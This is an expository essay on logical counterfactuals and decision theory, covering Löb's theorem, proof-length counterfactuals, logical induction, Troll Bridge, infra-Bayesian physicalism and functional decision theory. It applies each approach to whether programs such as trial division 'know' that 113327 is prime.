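An agent that knows its own search order can also end up taking the smaller payoff. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) considers an agent that goes through the possible payoffs of each action in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. Suppose it tries 0 first for the ten-dollar bill and 5 first for the five-dollar bill. If PA proves that the agent won't take the ten, the agent will prove "A() = 10 → U() = 0", record a payoff of 0 for the ten, and take the five. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that if it is provable in PA that the agent won't take the ten, then the agent won't take it. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent won't take the ten.

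Vladimir Nesov suggested a repair known as "playing chicken with the universe". The agent first checks whether PA proves that it will not take some action, and if so, it takes that action at once. As long as PA proves only truths, the check never finds such a proof, so PA cannot rule out any of the agent's options. Benson-Tilsen shows that for agents of this simple kind, the only search order that guarantees the best result tries the best possible payoff first for every action, which has the same effect as Nesov's rule. However, the agent deliberately undermines its knowledge of itself. It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would keep the rule, or how to extend the rule to agents that reason with probabilities.

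Alternatively, the agent can work out what a different program would get by taking the ten dollars. Benson-Tilsen notes that this gives correct answers in simple worlds, and *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* proposes constructing counterfactual agents for much the same purpose. But an agent that reasons only about a substitute program no longer uses the fact that its opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a copy of itself, which was the reason for cooperating.

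Agents could also learn from experience by occasionally taking an action they would normally reject. *Embedded Agency* objects that an action taken unpredictably may have different results from the same action taken as a policy. An applicant for a job as a security guard might get away with one random theft, but an interviewer who can read the applicant's code won't hire one whose policy is to steal. This method can't be used for arithmetic, since nobody can run TRIAL on a composite 113327.

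Löb's theorem can also help agents. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) study "modal agents", which can read each other's code and choose according to what they can prove about each other. One of these, FairBot, cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, PA proves that if it proves both cooperate, then both do. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that both cooperate, so they do. The five-and-ten problem has the same circular pattern, but here the result is good.

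FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate with everyone, although it could safely exploit them. A more careful agent, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. PA is too weak to prove this about FairBot, because FairBot defects against a constant defector only if PA does not prove that the defector cooperates, and an inconsistent PA would prove that too. PrudentBot therefore uses PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. The approach covers only agents whose choices depend on what is provable, which excludes all five test programs.

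Each repair works by redesigning the agent. Christiano's test takes the program as given, and adding a rule for playing chicken to TRIAL would make it a different program. His test needs a way to separate genuine implications from spurious ones without changing the program.

### The shorter proof

Scott Garrabrant proposed a way to define counterfactuals using proofs at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that works on the theory of AI agents. He conjectured that if the shortest proof of "φ → ψ" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "φ → not ψ", then ψ would have been true if φ had been true. He deliberately left "much shorter" and the choice of proof system informal. He also intended only a sufficient condition, so it doesn't apply when the two proofs are of similar length.

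Sam Eisenstat refuted the conjecture in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* with the following example, in which A() is again the agent's action and U() is what the world pays:

```
A():  1 if PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10"
      2 otherwise

U():  5 for action 2
      10 for action 1, provided that PA is consistent
      0 for action 1, if PA is inconsistent
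```

Intuitively, the agent would have got 10 by taking action 1, since PA is consistent. But PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 0". To see why, let S be the statement "A() = 1 and U() is not 0", and assume S within PA.

1. PA is consistent, because otherwise action 1 would have paid 0.
2. The agent took action 1, so its search succeeded. PA therefore proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10".
3. PA can verify that this proof exists, and A's code then tells it what the agent does. So PA also proves "A() = 1".
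4. PA therefore proves that the agent takes action 1 and gets 10. Since PA is consistent, it cannot also refute S, so adding S to PA as an axiom would not produce a contradiction.

PA with S added therefore proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory of this kind can do that only if it is inconsistent. So PA with S added is inconsistent, which means that PA refutes S. That is, PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0.

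PA does not prove the opposite, "A() = 1 → U() is not 0", because "PA is inconsistent" is true in some nonstandard models of PA. In such a model, PA proves everything, so the agent's search succeeds and it takes action 1. The inconsistency also makes U() equal 0.

Only one of the two implications has a proof, so according to the conjecture, the agent would have got nothing from action 1. By the same reasoning, PA would have been inconsistent if the agent had taken action 1, even though choosing between two payoffs cannot affect the consistency of arithmetic.

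The example still works when both proofs exist. Suppose the agent searches only proofs up to some length n. The argument for a payoff of 0 still works, and its length grows only in proportion to the logarithm of n. PA can now also prove that action 1 would give a payoff of 10, because a proof can include every step of the search, show that the search fails, and derive that the agent does not take action 1. But this proof must be longer than n, since otherwise the agent would have found it and taken action 1.

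If this agent searched for proofs from PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, it would quickly prove that action 1 yields 10 and take that action. But if U() checked the consistency of this stronger theory instead, the same argument would apply.

Eisenstat blames step 2, which is valid but reasons backwards, from the action to the success of the search that caused it. When we ask what would happen if a smoke detector went off during a test, we shouldn't conclude that the kitchen would be full of smoke. In causal models, we avoid this mistake by cutting the link between an event and its causes before working out its effects. Logic has no agreed equivalent of that cut. The short argument about TRIAL seems to go in the right direction, from the number's factors to the remainders and then to the output, but we can't tell a proof's direction from its length.

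*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to rescue the idea by turning proof lengths into something like probabilities. Let d(ψ) be the length of the shortest proof of ψ from a set of axioms that includes the supposition. The value of ψ is then

v(ψ) = d(not ψ) / (d(ψ) + d(not ψ)).

For example, if ψ has a proof of 10 lines and its negation needs 990, ψ gets the value 0.99. The new proposal also adds the facts we want to keep as axioms, even if they contradict the supposition. In Eisenstat's example, we add "PA is consistent". A short proof then leads from "A() = 1" to a payoff of 10, and the proof of a payoff of 0 is longer because it has to include Gödel's theorem. That gives the intuitive answer, but according to a note at the top of the post, Eisenstat found a counterexample to this version too. *Counterfactual Induction* later developed the approach into an algorithm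 that assigns values to statements in impossible worlds according to proof length. These values required a more general notion than ordinary probability.

### Proof length and the test programs

Eisenstat's counterexample involves a program that searches for proofs about itself. The test programs don't do this, so proof length might still work for them.

For a given program, let a be the length of the shortest proof that it returns 0 if 113327 is composite, and let b be the length of the shortest proof that it returns 1 if 113327 is composite. Let p be the length of the shortest proof that 113327 is prime. The program can't return both 0 and 1, so the first two proofs together prove that 113327 is prime, and p is at most a + b plus a few lines. A proof that 113327 is prime can also be extended in a few lines to prove either implication, because it shows that 113327 is not composite. So neither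 a nor b can be much larger than p.

So when one implication has a much shorter proof than the other, the longer proof is about as long as the proof that 113327 is prime. TRIAL passes the test if proving "if 113327 is composite, TRIAL returns 0" takes much less work than proving that 113327 is prime.

This follows from a general argument that every composite number has a factor among the numbers TRIAL tries. The argument is the same for every number, so its length hardly depends on 113327. If proving that 113327 is prime required carrying out 335 divisions, the general argument would probably be much shorter, and TRIAL would know that the number is prime.

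But a shorter proof that 113327 is prime starts from FERMAT's calculation that 2¹¹³³²⁶ leaves remainder 1 on division by 113327. Let r be any prime factor of 113327. Then 2¹¹³³²⁶ also leaves remainder 1 on division by r, so the smallest positive exponent n for which 2ⁿ does so must divide 113326, which is 2 × 56663. Since 56663 is prime, n is 1, 2 or a multiple of 56663. If n were 1 or 2, r would divide 2 − 1 = 1 or 2² − 1 = 3, which is impossible because 3 is not a factor of 113327. So n is at least 56663. Since n is also less than r, every prime factor of 113327 is greater than 56663. If 113327 were composite, it would have a prime factor no greater than 336, so it is prime.

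The proof must still show that 56663 is prime. Since 56662 is 2 × 41 × 691, the same method reduces this to showing that 691 is prime, which takes only 25 divisions. The full proof takes about thirty squarings to compute two large powers, plus a few dozen smaller calculations, which is much less work than TRIAL does.

TRIAL's advantage is therefore smaller than it looks, and may not exist in some proof systems. PA has no built-in notation for programs, so a proof in PA has to encode each run as a number and use induction to show what a loop does. That could easily take more lines than the arithmetic above. The shortest proofs of both implications would then use the primality of 113327, and their lengths would be too close to support a verdict. The general argument should do better on very large primes, since known methods of proving primality need more steps as the numbers grow.

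For small primes, the result can reverse. On 7, TRIAL divides by 2, gets remainder 1, and returns 1, since 3² is more than 7. The proof that it returns 1 repeats this one division. Showing that it would return 0 if 7 were composite takes either the general argument or a proof that 7 is prime, and both are probably longer. So TRIAL might count as knowing that 113327 is prime but not that 7 is. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* notes that its values stay away from 0 and 1 when a supposition quickly leads to a contradiction. It suggests that this may be a virtue, because a mathematician could say a fair amount about a world where Fermat's Last Theorem is false but not about one where some trivial fact is false. As an account of knowledge, though, the result for 7 is backwards, because 7 is one of the numbers TRIAL handles most easily.

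The other programs give these results on 113327:

| Program | Output with the shorter proof | Reason | Intended verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIAL | 0, if the general argument is short enough | A factor makes a division exact | Knows |
| CONSTANT | 1 | The code allows no other output | Does not know |
| Returns 1 on 113327, otherwise runs TRIAL | 1 | The first instruction settles it | Does not know |
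| TABLE | 1 | The number is on the list | Disputed |
| FERMAT | 1 | The power of 2 takes 16 squarings | Very probably knows |
| LASTDIGIT | 1 | The number ends in 7 | Has weak evidence |

In the third row, proof length successfully separates the program with the special case from TRIAL. Ordering impossible worlds by reliability could not do this, because both programs are right about every number. Proof length works because the only way to show that the program with the special case would return 0 on 113327 if that number were composite is to show that 113327 is prime.

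FERMAT gets the wrong verdict. There is no general proof that it returns 0 on composite numbers, because it sometimes doesn't. The proof that it returns 1 is its own calculation, while proving that 113327 is prime by the method above requires that calculation and more. Converting the lengths into values with the formula for v doesn't help much. FERMAT would get an intermediate value that depends on how long it takes to prove that 56663 is prime, not on how rarely FERMAT makes mistakes. LASTDIGIT would get almost the same value as CONSTANT.

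TABLE fails because a lookup is short, provided that the proof can reach the right entry without going through all the earlier ones. In a sorted list of the 78,498 primes below a million, a binary search finds 113327 in at most 17 comparisons, but a proof that followed a search from the start of the list would have to pass more than ten thousand entries.

The verdict on TABLE also depends on the choice of axioms, even when the programs and the theorems of arithmetic stay the same. Suppose we add the axiom that TABLE's list contains exactly the primes up to a million. PA could already prove this by checking every number, so no new theorems follow. But we can now get from "113327 is composite" to "113327 is not on the list" and then to "TABLE returns 0" in a couple of lines, which is shorter than a lookup. TABLE would therefore count as knowing that 113327 is prime. The same axiom would weaken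 the case that TRIAL knows this, because looking up 113327 would now be enough to prove it prime.

Whether a program counts as knowing something can depend on an unsolved problem. In 1976, Gary Miller published a fast primality test that is correct on every number if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. Nobody has proved the hypothesis. Even if it is true, the general argument that the test returns 0 on composite numbers can be no shorter than the shortest proof that the test is correct. Two programs could therefore do equally good work on the same number and get different verdicts because one is harder to prove correct. Rewriting TRIAL in obscure code would have the same effect, just as rewriting the world in the five-and-ten problem lengthens the honest proof but not the spurious one.

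The strange result for 7 makes more sense if we consider the program's user. Someone who can prove that TRIAL is correct, but has not worked out whether 113327 is prime, learns something useful from its output. They gain almost nothing from running it on 7, because they can do the one division themselves. Proof length measures this advantage over working out the answer directly, so TRIAL counts as ignorant about 7 only because its user needed so little help.

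## Probabilities for mathematics not yet settled

Someone who can prove that TRIAL is correct, but has not worked out whether 113327 is prime, can give "113327 is composite" a nonzero probability, as they would for a coin toss they have not seen. The probability that TRIAL returns 0, given that 113327 is composite, is then an ordinary conditional probability and doesn't require dividing 0 by 0.

Logical uncertainty is a bounded reasoner's uncertainty about statements that mathematics already settles. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes a computer whose program we know but whose output we don't. We might be unsure because the input depended on a coin toss, in which case thinking harder won't help. Or the program might compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, and we haven't calculated that digit. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow the second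 kind of uncertainty, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is in fact even, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because a mathematical truth follows from anything. So anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 would have to be certain about the digit too.

### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues replace that rule with a weaker requirement about betting. Each sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner posts a price between 0 and 1 for each share and must buy or sell at that price. A price of 0.75 means the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of 75%. Meanwhile, a slow *deductive process* publishes theorems. By day n it might have published every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

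A *trader* is a rule that places orders based on the prices so far. It must compute its orders for day n in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, because of sentences like "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents". A trader that could switch abruptly from buying below 50 cents to selling at 50 cents or more would profit at any price. If the switch has to be gradual, there is a price at which the trader neither buys nor sells.

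Garrabrant and colleagues call a value for a trader's shares on day n plausible if it comes from labelling sentences true or false in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes the published theorems true. A trader *exploits* the market if the plausible values of its holdings, over all days, have a lower limit but no upper limit. For example, if "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents, a trader can buy one share a day, and once the theorem is published its profit grows by 50 cents a day. A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. If it is a theorem that at least one of two sentences holds, and their shares cost 20 and 30 cents, buying one of each costs 50 cents and pays at least a dollar.

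A *logical inductor* is a market that no such trader exploits. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable one exists for any deductive process. If a simple program can list a series of theorems that are hard to prove, a logical inductor eventually gives each one a high price long before its proof appears. If the digits of π are hard to predict, it learns to price "the nth digit of π is a 7" near 10 cents for large n. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) is a shorter account that presents the criterion as a way to model reasoners who are not logically omniscient.

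These guarantees hold only in the long run. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and there is no computable bound on when its prices become good. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a logical inductor remains one if we change its prices on finitely many days, for instance by setting every price on day 23 to zero. The criterion therefore does not constrain the price of "113327 is composite" on any particular day. To judge what a program knows, we have to choose a specific inductor or a specific observer, and the answer can depend on that choice.

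### What a conditional price means

Garrabrant and colleagues define the conditional price of φ given ψ as

P(φ given ψ) = P(φ and ψ) / P(ψ) if P(φ and ψ) is less than P(ψ), and 1 otherwise.

The second clause is there partly because an inductor may take a while to learn how "and" works. In their example, on day 17 it prices ψ at 0.01 and "φ and ψ" at 0.12, which would make the conditional probability 1,200%. The clause also gives every φ the value 1 when ψ has a price of 0. They call this convention nonstandard but convenient, and suggest that readers either ignore such cases or justify it by the rule that anything follows from a contradiction.

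"Logical Induction" proves that conditioning all of a logical inductor's prices on a sentence ψ gives a logical inductor for its original axioms plus ψ. This is a strong result when ψ is consistent with those axioms. For example, we can start with an inductor that has no axioms of arithmetic, condition it on the axioms of PA, and get one that reasons well about arithmetic.

When ψ is "113327 is composite", the theorem is true but places no constraint on prices. Once the deductive process has refuted ψ, no labelling makes ψ and all the published theorems true, so a trader's holdings have no further plausible values. There are only finitely many values from earlier days, so they have an upper limit, and no trader exploits the market, whatever its prices.

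Garrabrant and colleagues list counterpossibles among their open problems. In 1993, a mathematician who was asked what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false would have described elliptic curves that lack a property called modularity. After the proof, classical logic also allows the answer that 1 = 2. The first answer seems better, and an inductor's prices from before the proof probably reflect it, but Garrabrant and colleagues have no guarantee of this.

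### The programs before anyone has done the divisions

An observer might have read the code of each test program and understood why it works, but have done no arithmetic on 113327 and not even noticed its last digit. About one in 11.6 numbers of that size is prime, so the observer, treating 113327 as typical, assigns probability 0.086 to "113327 is prime" and 0.914 to "113327 is composite".

LASTDIGIT returns 0 on six numbers out of ten, all of them composite at this size. The probability of "113327 is composite and LASTDIGIT returns 0" is therefore 0.6, and the conditional probability that LASTDIGIT returns 0, given that 113327 is composite, is 0.6 / 0.914, or about 0.66. For FERMAT, the observer may know that only 245 of the 921,500 composite numbers below a million pass the test, which puts the conditional probability above 0.999. For TABLE, suppose the observer thinks that misprints have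 put one composite in a thousand on the list, and that no primes are missing.

The table also includes two other programs. One returns 1 on 113327 and otherwise runs TRIAL. The other ignores its input and returns 1 or 0 depending on the 87,653rd digit of π. Suppose this last program returns 1.

| Program | Probability that it returns 0, given composite | Probability of prime, given that it returns 1 | Intended verdict |
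|---|---|---|---|
| TRIAL | 1 | 1 | Knows |
| FERMAT | Above 0.999 | Above 0.99 | Very probably knows |
| TABLE | 0.999 | 0.99 | Disputed |
| LASTDIGIT | 0.66 | 0.21 | Has weak evidence |
| Digit of π | 0.5 | 0.09 | Does not know |
| Returns 1 on 113327, otherwise runs TRIAL | 0 | 0.09 | Does not know |
| CONSTANT | 0 | 0.09 | Does not know |

These are the best verdicts so far. FERMAT scores just below TRIAL, and LASTDIGIT scores between FERMAT and CONSTANT. The program with the special case scores 0, because an observer can tell from its first instruction what it returns on 113327. TABLE's score depends on how much the observer trusts the list, which is roughly what people disagree about.

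The π program shows that Christiano's "probably" needs a second condition. Its output has nothing to do with primes, yet its chance of returning 0 if the number is composite is 0.5, not far below LASTDIGIT's. It is equally likely to return 0 if the number is prime, which LASTDIGIT never does. The second condition, which concerns what the program returns if the number is prime, is Nozick's adherence condition. It was trivial for computations when we judged it by possible worlds, but it is not trivial for an observer who hasn't run the program. The third column combines the two conditions and shows that seeing the π program return 1 leaves the probability of "prime" unchanged at about 0.09.

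Prices also avoid the problem that Miller's primality test raised for proof lengths. An observer who has seen the test answer correctly for many numbers can be nearly certain that it would return 0 on a composite one, even without a proof that it always does. An inductor learns from such records, so Miller's test could score almost as well as TRIAL.

### After the number turns out to be prime

Suppose the observer now tries dividing 113327 by every number from 2 to 100 and finds that none divides it exactly. Its probability for "composite" falls from 0.914 to roughly 0.3. TRIAL still scores 1, because if the number is composite, it must have a factor between 101 and 336, and TRIAL would find it. The version of TRIAL that stops at 100 now scores 0, because the observer has done all the divisions that version does and knows that it returns 1.

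After the division by 336, "113327 is composite" and "113327 is composite and TRIAL returns 0" both have a price of 0, so the ratio is 0/0. Garrabrant and colleagues set this ratio to 1 by convention, which is the value we wanted for TRIAL. But CONSTANT also gets 1 for returning 0, and both programs get 1 for returning 1, just as vacuism makes all four counterfactuals true.

An actual inductor may not reach a price of exactly 0 on any given day, but a tiny price causes nearly the same problem. If the price of "composite" is 0.00005 and the price of "composite and TRIAL returns 0" is 0.00002, the ratio of the second to the first is 0.4, and raising the second price by just 0.00002 would double it. Traders have little reason to correct such a small pricing error, so the ratio could be almost anything.

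People seem to manage better than this, perhaps because they never fully trust their own calculations. Someone who has done 335 divisions by hand might allow one chance in a thousand that they made a mistake. If the number is composite, they must have missed a factor, and they would expect TRIAL to find it. Their conditional probability is sensible only because they might have made a mistake. A logical inductor cannot rely on the same doubt, because the plausible values it has to respect exclude every labelling that contradicts a published theorem.

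### Whose ignorance, and at what stage?

This approach therefore defines what a program knows relative to an observer's ignorance at some chosen stage. The stage has to be late enough for the observer to understand the program. Someone who has skimmed the program with the special case and missed its first instruction will mistake it for TRIAL and give it the full score. The stage also has to be early enough that the observer has not worked out the output. An observer who notices that 113327 ends in 7 already knows that LASTDIGIT returns 1, so its score drops from 0.66 to 0. An observer who finds 113327 on TABLE's list will conclude that the list has a misprint if 113327 is composite, so TABLE's score also drops to 0.

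For some programs there may be no suitable stage. As with proof length, TRIAL's run on 7 gets no credit, because an observer who understands TRIAL surely knows that 7 is prime. If a program is so obscure that running it is the quickest way to understand it, the observer learns its output before learning why the output is right.

Christiano's definition of being better informed already includes a set of beliefs E, which is used to judge two others. Using E as the observer would avoid another arbitrary choice. But E would have to be ignorant of each fact in question while understanding every program that might know it, and a single E is unlikely to do this for both 7 and 113327. The supervisor A[C] is a worse choice because it is supposed to know everything that C has worked out. Once it does, the conditional probabilities it would need have lost their meaning.

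We could set the stage as the last day before the deductive process outputs "113327 is prime". This avoids circularity, since the rule doesn't mention knowledge. But if the process outputs theorems in order of proof length, proof length regains much of its old influence. Changing the order would change the day, and therefore the verdicts, even if every program and arithmetical fact stayed the same.

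### Keeping the probability above zero

Decision theorists have the same trouble with actions, because an agent that is sure it will not take an action cannot condition on taking it. They have tried to prevent this through *exploration*, in which the agent acts at random in a small fraction of cases so that no action has probability zero.

*An environment for studying counterfactuals* explains why this is not enough, citing a problem called Agent Simulates Predictor. As with the job applicant's one random theft, a random act does not show the results of a policy. For example, a predictor might fill a box with a large prize only if it expects the agent to leave a smaller prize behind. If the agent normally takes both and the predictor can't tell when it will explore, the box is empty even in the rare rounds when the agent leaves the small prize, so the agent concludes that leaving it only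 costs money.

*Early exploration* tries to fix this by using an early stage of a logical inductor to determine when the agent explores. A predictor can run that early stage too, and so predict when the agent will explore. But the later stages of the inductor can also predict this, so in an ordinary round they again assign negligible probability to the agent taking the other action.

The post proposes an environment that tests how an agent handles this difficulty. The agent receives a prior, which is a probability distribution that correctly describes its own behaviour, and an observation, which may reveal whether it is about to explore. For each action, it must state a distribution over what would happen. It then usually takes the action with the highest expected payoff, but occasionally explores by taking a random one. Its score depends on its payoff and on how accurate its forecast was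 for the action it took. An agent that ignores the observation can make its forecasts by conditioning the prior on each action, and it does fairly well. An agent that uses the observation should do better, but if it learns that it won't explore, some actions have probability zero and it can't condition on them.

The agent that ignores its observation is like the observer who stops before doing the divisions. Both get usable conditionals by refusing to use something they could know, but they lose whatever else they would have learned from it.

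A reader of the post called exploration a hack, because an agent that has not finished thinking should already be unsure what it will do. Another reader asked why, in that case, algorithms for choosing among slot machines nearly always explore. The reply was that a gambler with many rounds explores to learn which machine pays best, whereas in a single round exploration only makes a conditional probability well defined. Exploration is not available for 113327. We could instead require the observer to assign "composite" a probability of at least 0.001, but that would not determine how to divide the 0.001 between "TRIAL returns 0" and "TRIAL returns 1".

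### The troll under the bridge

A positive probability doesn't guarantee a sensible conditional either. Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* shows this with a version of Eisenstat's counterexample to the conjecture about proof lengths. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely, 0 for staying on its own side, and −10 if a troll blows up the bridge, which the troll does if the agent crosses for a bad reason. In the purely logical version, the agent acts on proofs in PA and the bad reason is that PA is inconsistent. The agent proves that crossing would lead to an explosion, so it stays. Demski can understand why the agent stays, since it cannot prove that its own logic is consistent, but not why it is certain that the bridge would have exploded.

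An agent that reasons with probabilities ought to weigh a small risk against a large gain. Suppose it gives probability 1 to whatever PA proves and follows these rules:

- If the probability of crossing is 0, cross.
- If the probability of staying is 0, stay.
- Otherwise, take the action with the higher expected payoff, and stay if they are equal.

The first two rules are a form of playing chicken with the universe, and they keep both actions possible. The troll now blows up the bridge if the first rule causes the agent to cross. Let X be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

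1. Suppose that PA proves X and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent gives X probability 1. So unless it gave crossing a probability of 0, it expected −10 from crossing and 0 from staying.
3. The third rule would then have made it stay, and the second rule never makes it cross. It must have crossed because of the first rule.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if PA proves X, then X is true. This argument uses only the rules of the agent and the troll, so PA can prove it.
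6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.
7. The agent gives X probability 1, expects −10 from crossing, and stays.

In reality the agent assigns crossing a probability above 0, since otherwise it would have crossed. The conditional probability of an explosion given crossing is therefore well defined and equals 1. The agent refuses to cross however small the loss from an explosion is. It would refuse a gain of 10 points even if an explosion lost it only a millionth of a point.

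Exploration does not help, because random crossing also counts as a bad reason, so the same argument applies. Demski also describes, without giving details, an exploring agent that uses a logical inductor and faces the bridge repeatedly. It may cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops. That result depends on how quickly a proof makes the agent certain. An agent whose probabilities respond to proofs more loosely might go on crossing, but then making its beliefs about mathematics more accurate would make its decisions worse.

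One reader thought the agent's reasoning was sane. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It has then proved its own consistency, which means it is inconsistent and should stay. The reply was that a chess player considering an unusual move has to work out what the move leads to without first assuming that only a mad player would make it. Otherwise the player may avoid a good move because it looks mad, when it may look mad only because the player always avoids it.

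None of the test programs responds to the observer's beliefs, so this loop cannot arise for them. Conditional probability also allows reasoning backward from an action to its causes, which Eisenstat blamed in his own example, but this matters less in a test of knowledge. When we ask whether TRIAL knows that 113327 is prime, we want to know how good its output is as evidence, and the table of probabilities measures this. The remaining difficulty is choosing the observer and stage.

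### Which programs is the universe running?

Infra-Bayesianism lets a reasoner leave a question open without assigning probabilities to its answers. The reasoner holds a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, and judges each plan by its worst result under any distribution in the set. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies this method to agents that learn by trial and error and whose model of the world may be wrong. The paper distinguishes ordinary uncertainty, which an agent can average over, from Knightian uncertainty, which it should not average over.

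Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, use such sets to define which programs a physical universe is running. They want an agent to be able to locate itself in a universe described only by physics, by finding where the universe runs its code and on which inputs. In their theory, a *computational universe* assigns an output to every program in some finite collection, whether or not the output is correct. A hypothesis is a set of distributions over pairs, each made up of a computational universe and a state of the physical world. (Strictly, the probabilities in each distribution may add up to less than 1.)

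The *bridge transform* adds a third item to each pair, a set of computational universes that represents what the physical world has settled about programs. The actual computational universe must belong to this set. If we replace it with other computational universes in any way and discard the cases that fall outside the set, the hypothesis must still allow the result. Roughly, the physical world has not settled a program's output if we could change that output without changing the physics. The universe runs a program if every computational universe in the set gives that program the same output.

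A working computer displays TRIAL's output on 113327, which is either 1 or 0. The hypothesis leaves open which value TRIAL returns, but does not allow TRIAL to return 0 while the screen shows 1. When the screen shows 1, the set can therefore contain only universes where TRIAL returns 1, so the computer is running TRIAL. A rock looks the same whichever value TRIAL returns, so the set can contain universes of both kinds, and we don't have to say that the rock is running TRIAL.

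This distinction fails with ordinary probabilities. Suppose a single distribution gives "TRIAL returns 1" and "TRIAL returns 0" a probability of one half each, with the same rock in both cases. If the rock left the output open, we should be able to change every 0 to a 1. But that would give "TRIAL returns 1" a probability of 1, and the hypothesis allows only one half. To account for the full probability, we would have to say that the rock settles the output in each case, and is therefore running TRIAL. The same argument applies to every other program, so the universe would be running all of them. With Knightian uncertainty, the hypothesis already allows all the probability to go to either output, so the rock can leave the output open.

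Kosoy and Appel were not trying to define knowledge, but their definition gives promising results if we ask whether a machine's screen settles what TRIAL returns on 113327. A machine running CONSTANT or the program with the special case shows 1 either way, so it settles nothing. For FERMAT, the hypothesis can assign a very small chance to the screen showing 1 if TRIAL returns 0. The probability that the screen leaves TRIAL's output open is then no greater than that chance. TABLE settles the question if somebody compiled its list by running TRIAL, because a different output would have meant a different list, but not if the list was a lucky guess. Since a physical hypothesis can include the machine's history, two copies of TABLE with identical code can get different results, as they should if the difference between a good textbook and René's document matters.

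The theory also avoids dividing by zero, because a hypothesis never has to assign a probability to 113327 being composite. It must still specify what the screen shows in that case. For a machine running TRIAL, the input to the bridge transform includes "the screen shows 0 if the number is composite", which is nearly the conditional that Christiano wanted to define. If the hypothesis instead includes the fact that 113327 is prime, every machine and every rock counts as having settled whether the number is prime.

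Kosoy and Appel's agent starts with a prior over many hypotheses, so whoever is asking would not choose the hypothesis. They expect the prior to favor simple hypotheses somewhat. A hypothesis on which TRIAL's machine shows 0 for every composite number is simpler than one that makes an exception for 113327. The simpler hypothesis also fits the machine's output on 113328, or on any other number that really is composite.

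## Changing the program instead of the mathematics

We can pause TRIAL, replace one of its remainders with 0, and let it continue, even though we can't make 113327 composite. Christiano's conditional may be about an altered run like this. The idea comes from causal modelling, which has a precise rule for supposing that something happened without its usual causes.

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from the values of its causes. In a model of a smoke detector, smoke determines the sensor's reading, the reading determines whether the alarm sounds, and the alarm determines whether people leave the building. An *intervention* overwrites the value of one variable and leaves the rules for the others unchanged. Pressing the test button overwrites the alarm's value, so people still leave, but the alarm is no longer evidence about smoke. The computer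 scientist Judea Pearl writes this intervention as do(alarm = on).

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) illustrates how this differs from conditional probability. A sensible person can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If we learn that she took the $1 bill, we will suspect she had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby who is paying $1,000 for $1 bills. But if she had taken the $1 bill instead of the $100 bill, she would be poorer.

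### Mathematical facts in a causal graph

Besides searching for proofs, Soares and Fallenstein tried to extend interventions to mathematics. In their Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs, an ordinary causal graph has separate nodes for the agent's action and its opponent's, with no arrow between them. Overwriting the agent's action doesn't change the opponent's, so the agent defects. Soares and Fallenstein add a node for A(), the output of the program that both players run, with an arrow to each player's action. Overwriting A() changes both actions, so the agent cooperates, but this means intervening on a mathematical fact.

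Yudkowsky and Soares build functional decision theory on this idea. An agent that follows the theory asks which output of its own decision procedure would have the best results. They compare the agent and anyone who predicts it accurately to two calculators working out 6288 + 1048. If both work properly, both show 7336, even if they are on opposite sides of the universe and have no shared history. Yudkowsky and Soares say the two displays *subjunctively depend* on the same function. If both calculators also happen to be pink, their colours don't depend on a common function in this way, because replacing one with a green calculator would not change the other's colour.

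In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or together with a visible $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000. If we overwrite the agent's physical action, the contents of the box don't change, so taking both always pays $1,000 more. If we instead overwrite the output of the agent's decision function, the prediction changes too. Leaving the $1,000 then pays $990,000 on average, and taking both pays $11,000.

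Ideally, the theory would have an operation that takes any mathematical sentence and works out what would be the case if it were true. Yudkowsky and Soares write that it is not clear how to define one, so they assume that the agent already has a graph showing how each mathematical fact affects everything else, and they apply Pearl's operation to that graph. They call finding this structure "perhaps the largest open problem" for their theory.

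They think the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical, partly because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, were false. But nobody has proved or disproved the conjecture, so the example shows only that people can reason about a statement being false when they don't know whether it is.

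### Which way the arrows point

Soares and Fallenstein describe two obstacles to drawing such a graph. The first is deciding what the nodes are. A method for finding copies of the agent's program would have to recognise a copy written in another programming language or deliberately disguised. In their longer paper, they add that a very accurate model of the world might consist of molecules, with no algorithms marked in it. Even finding every exact copy would not be enough, because an opponent might do what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise.

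The second obstacle is working out how a change to one node affects the others. A different output from the agent's program would affect a program that calls it. The effect is less clear for a program that never mentions the agent's program but relies on a rough model of how the agent behaves.

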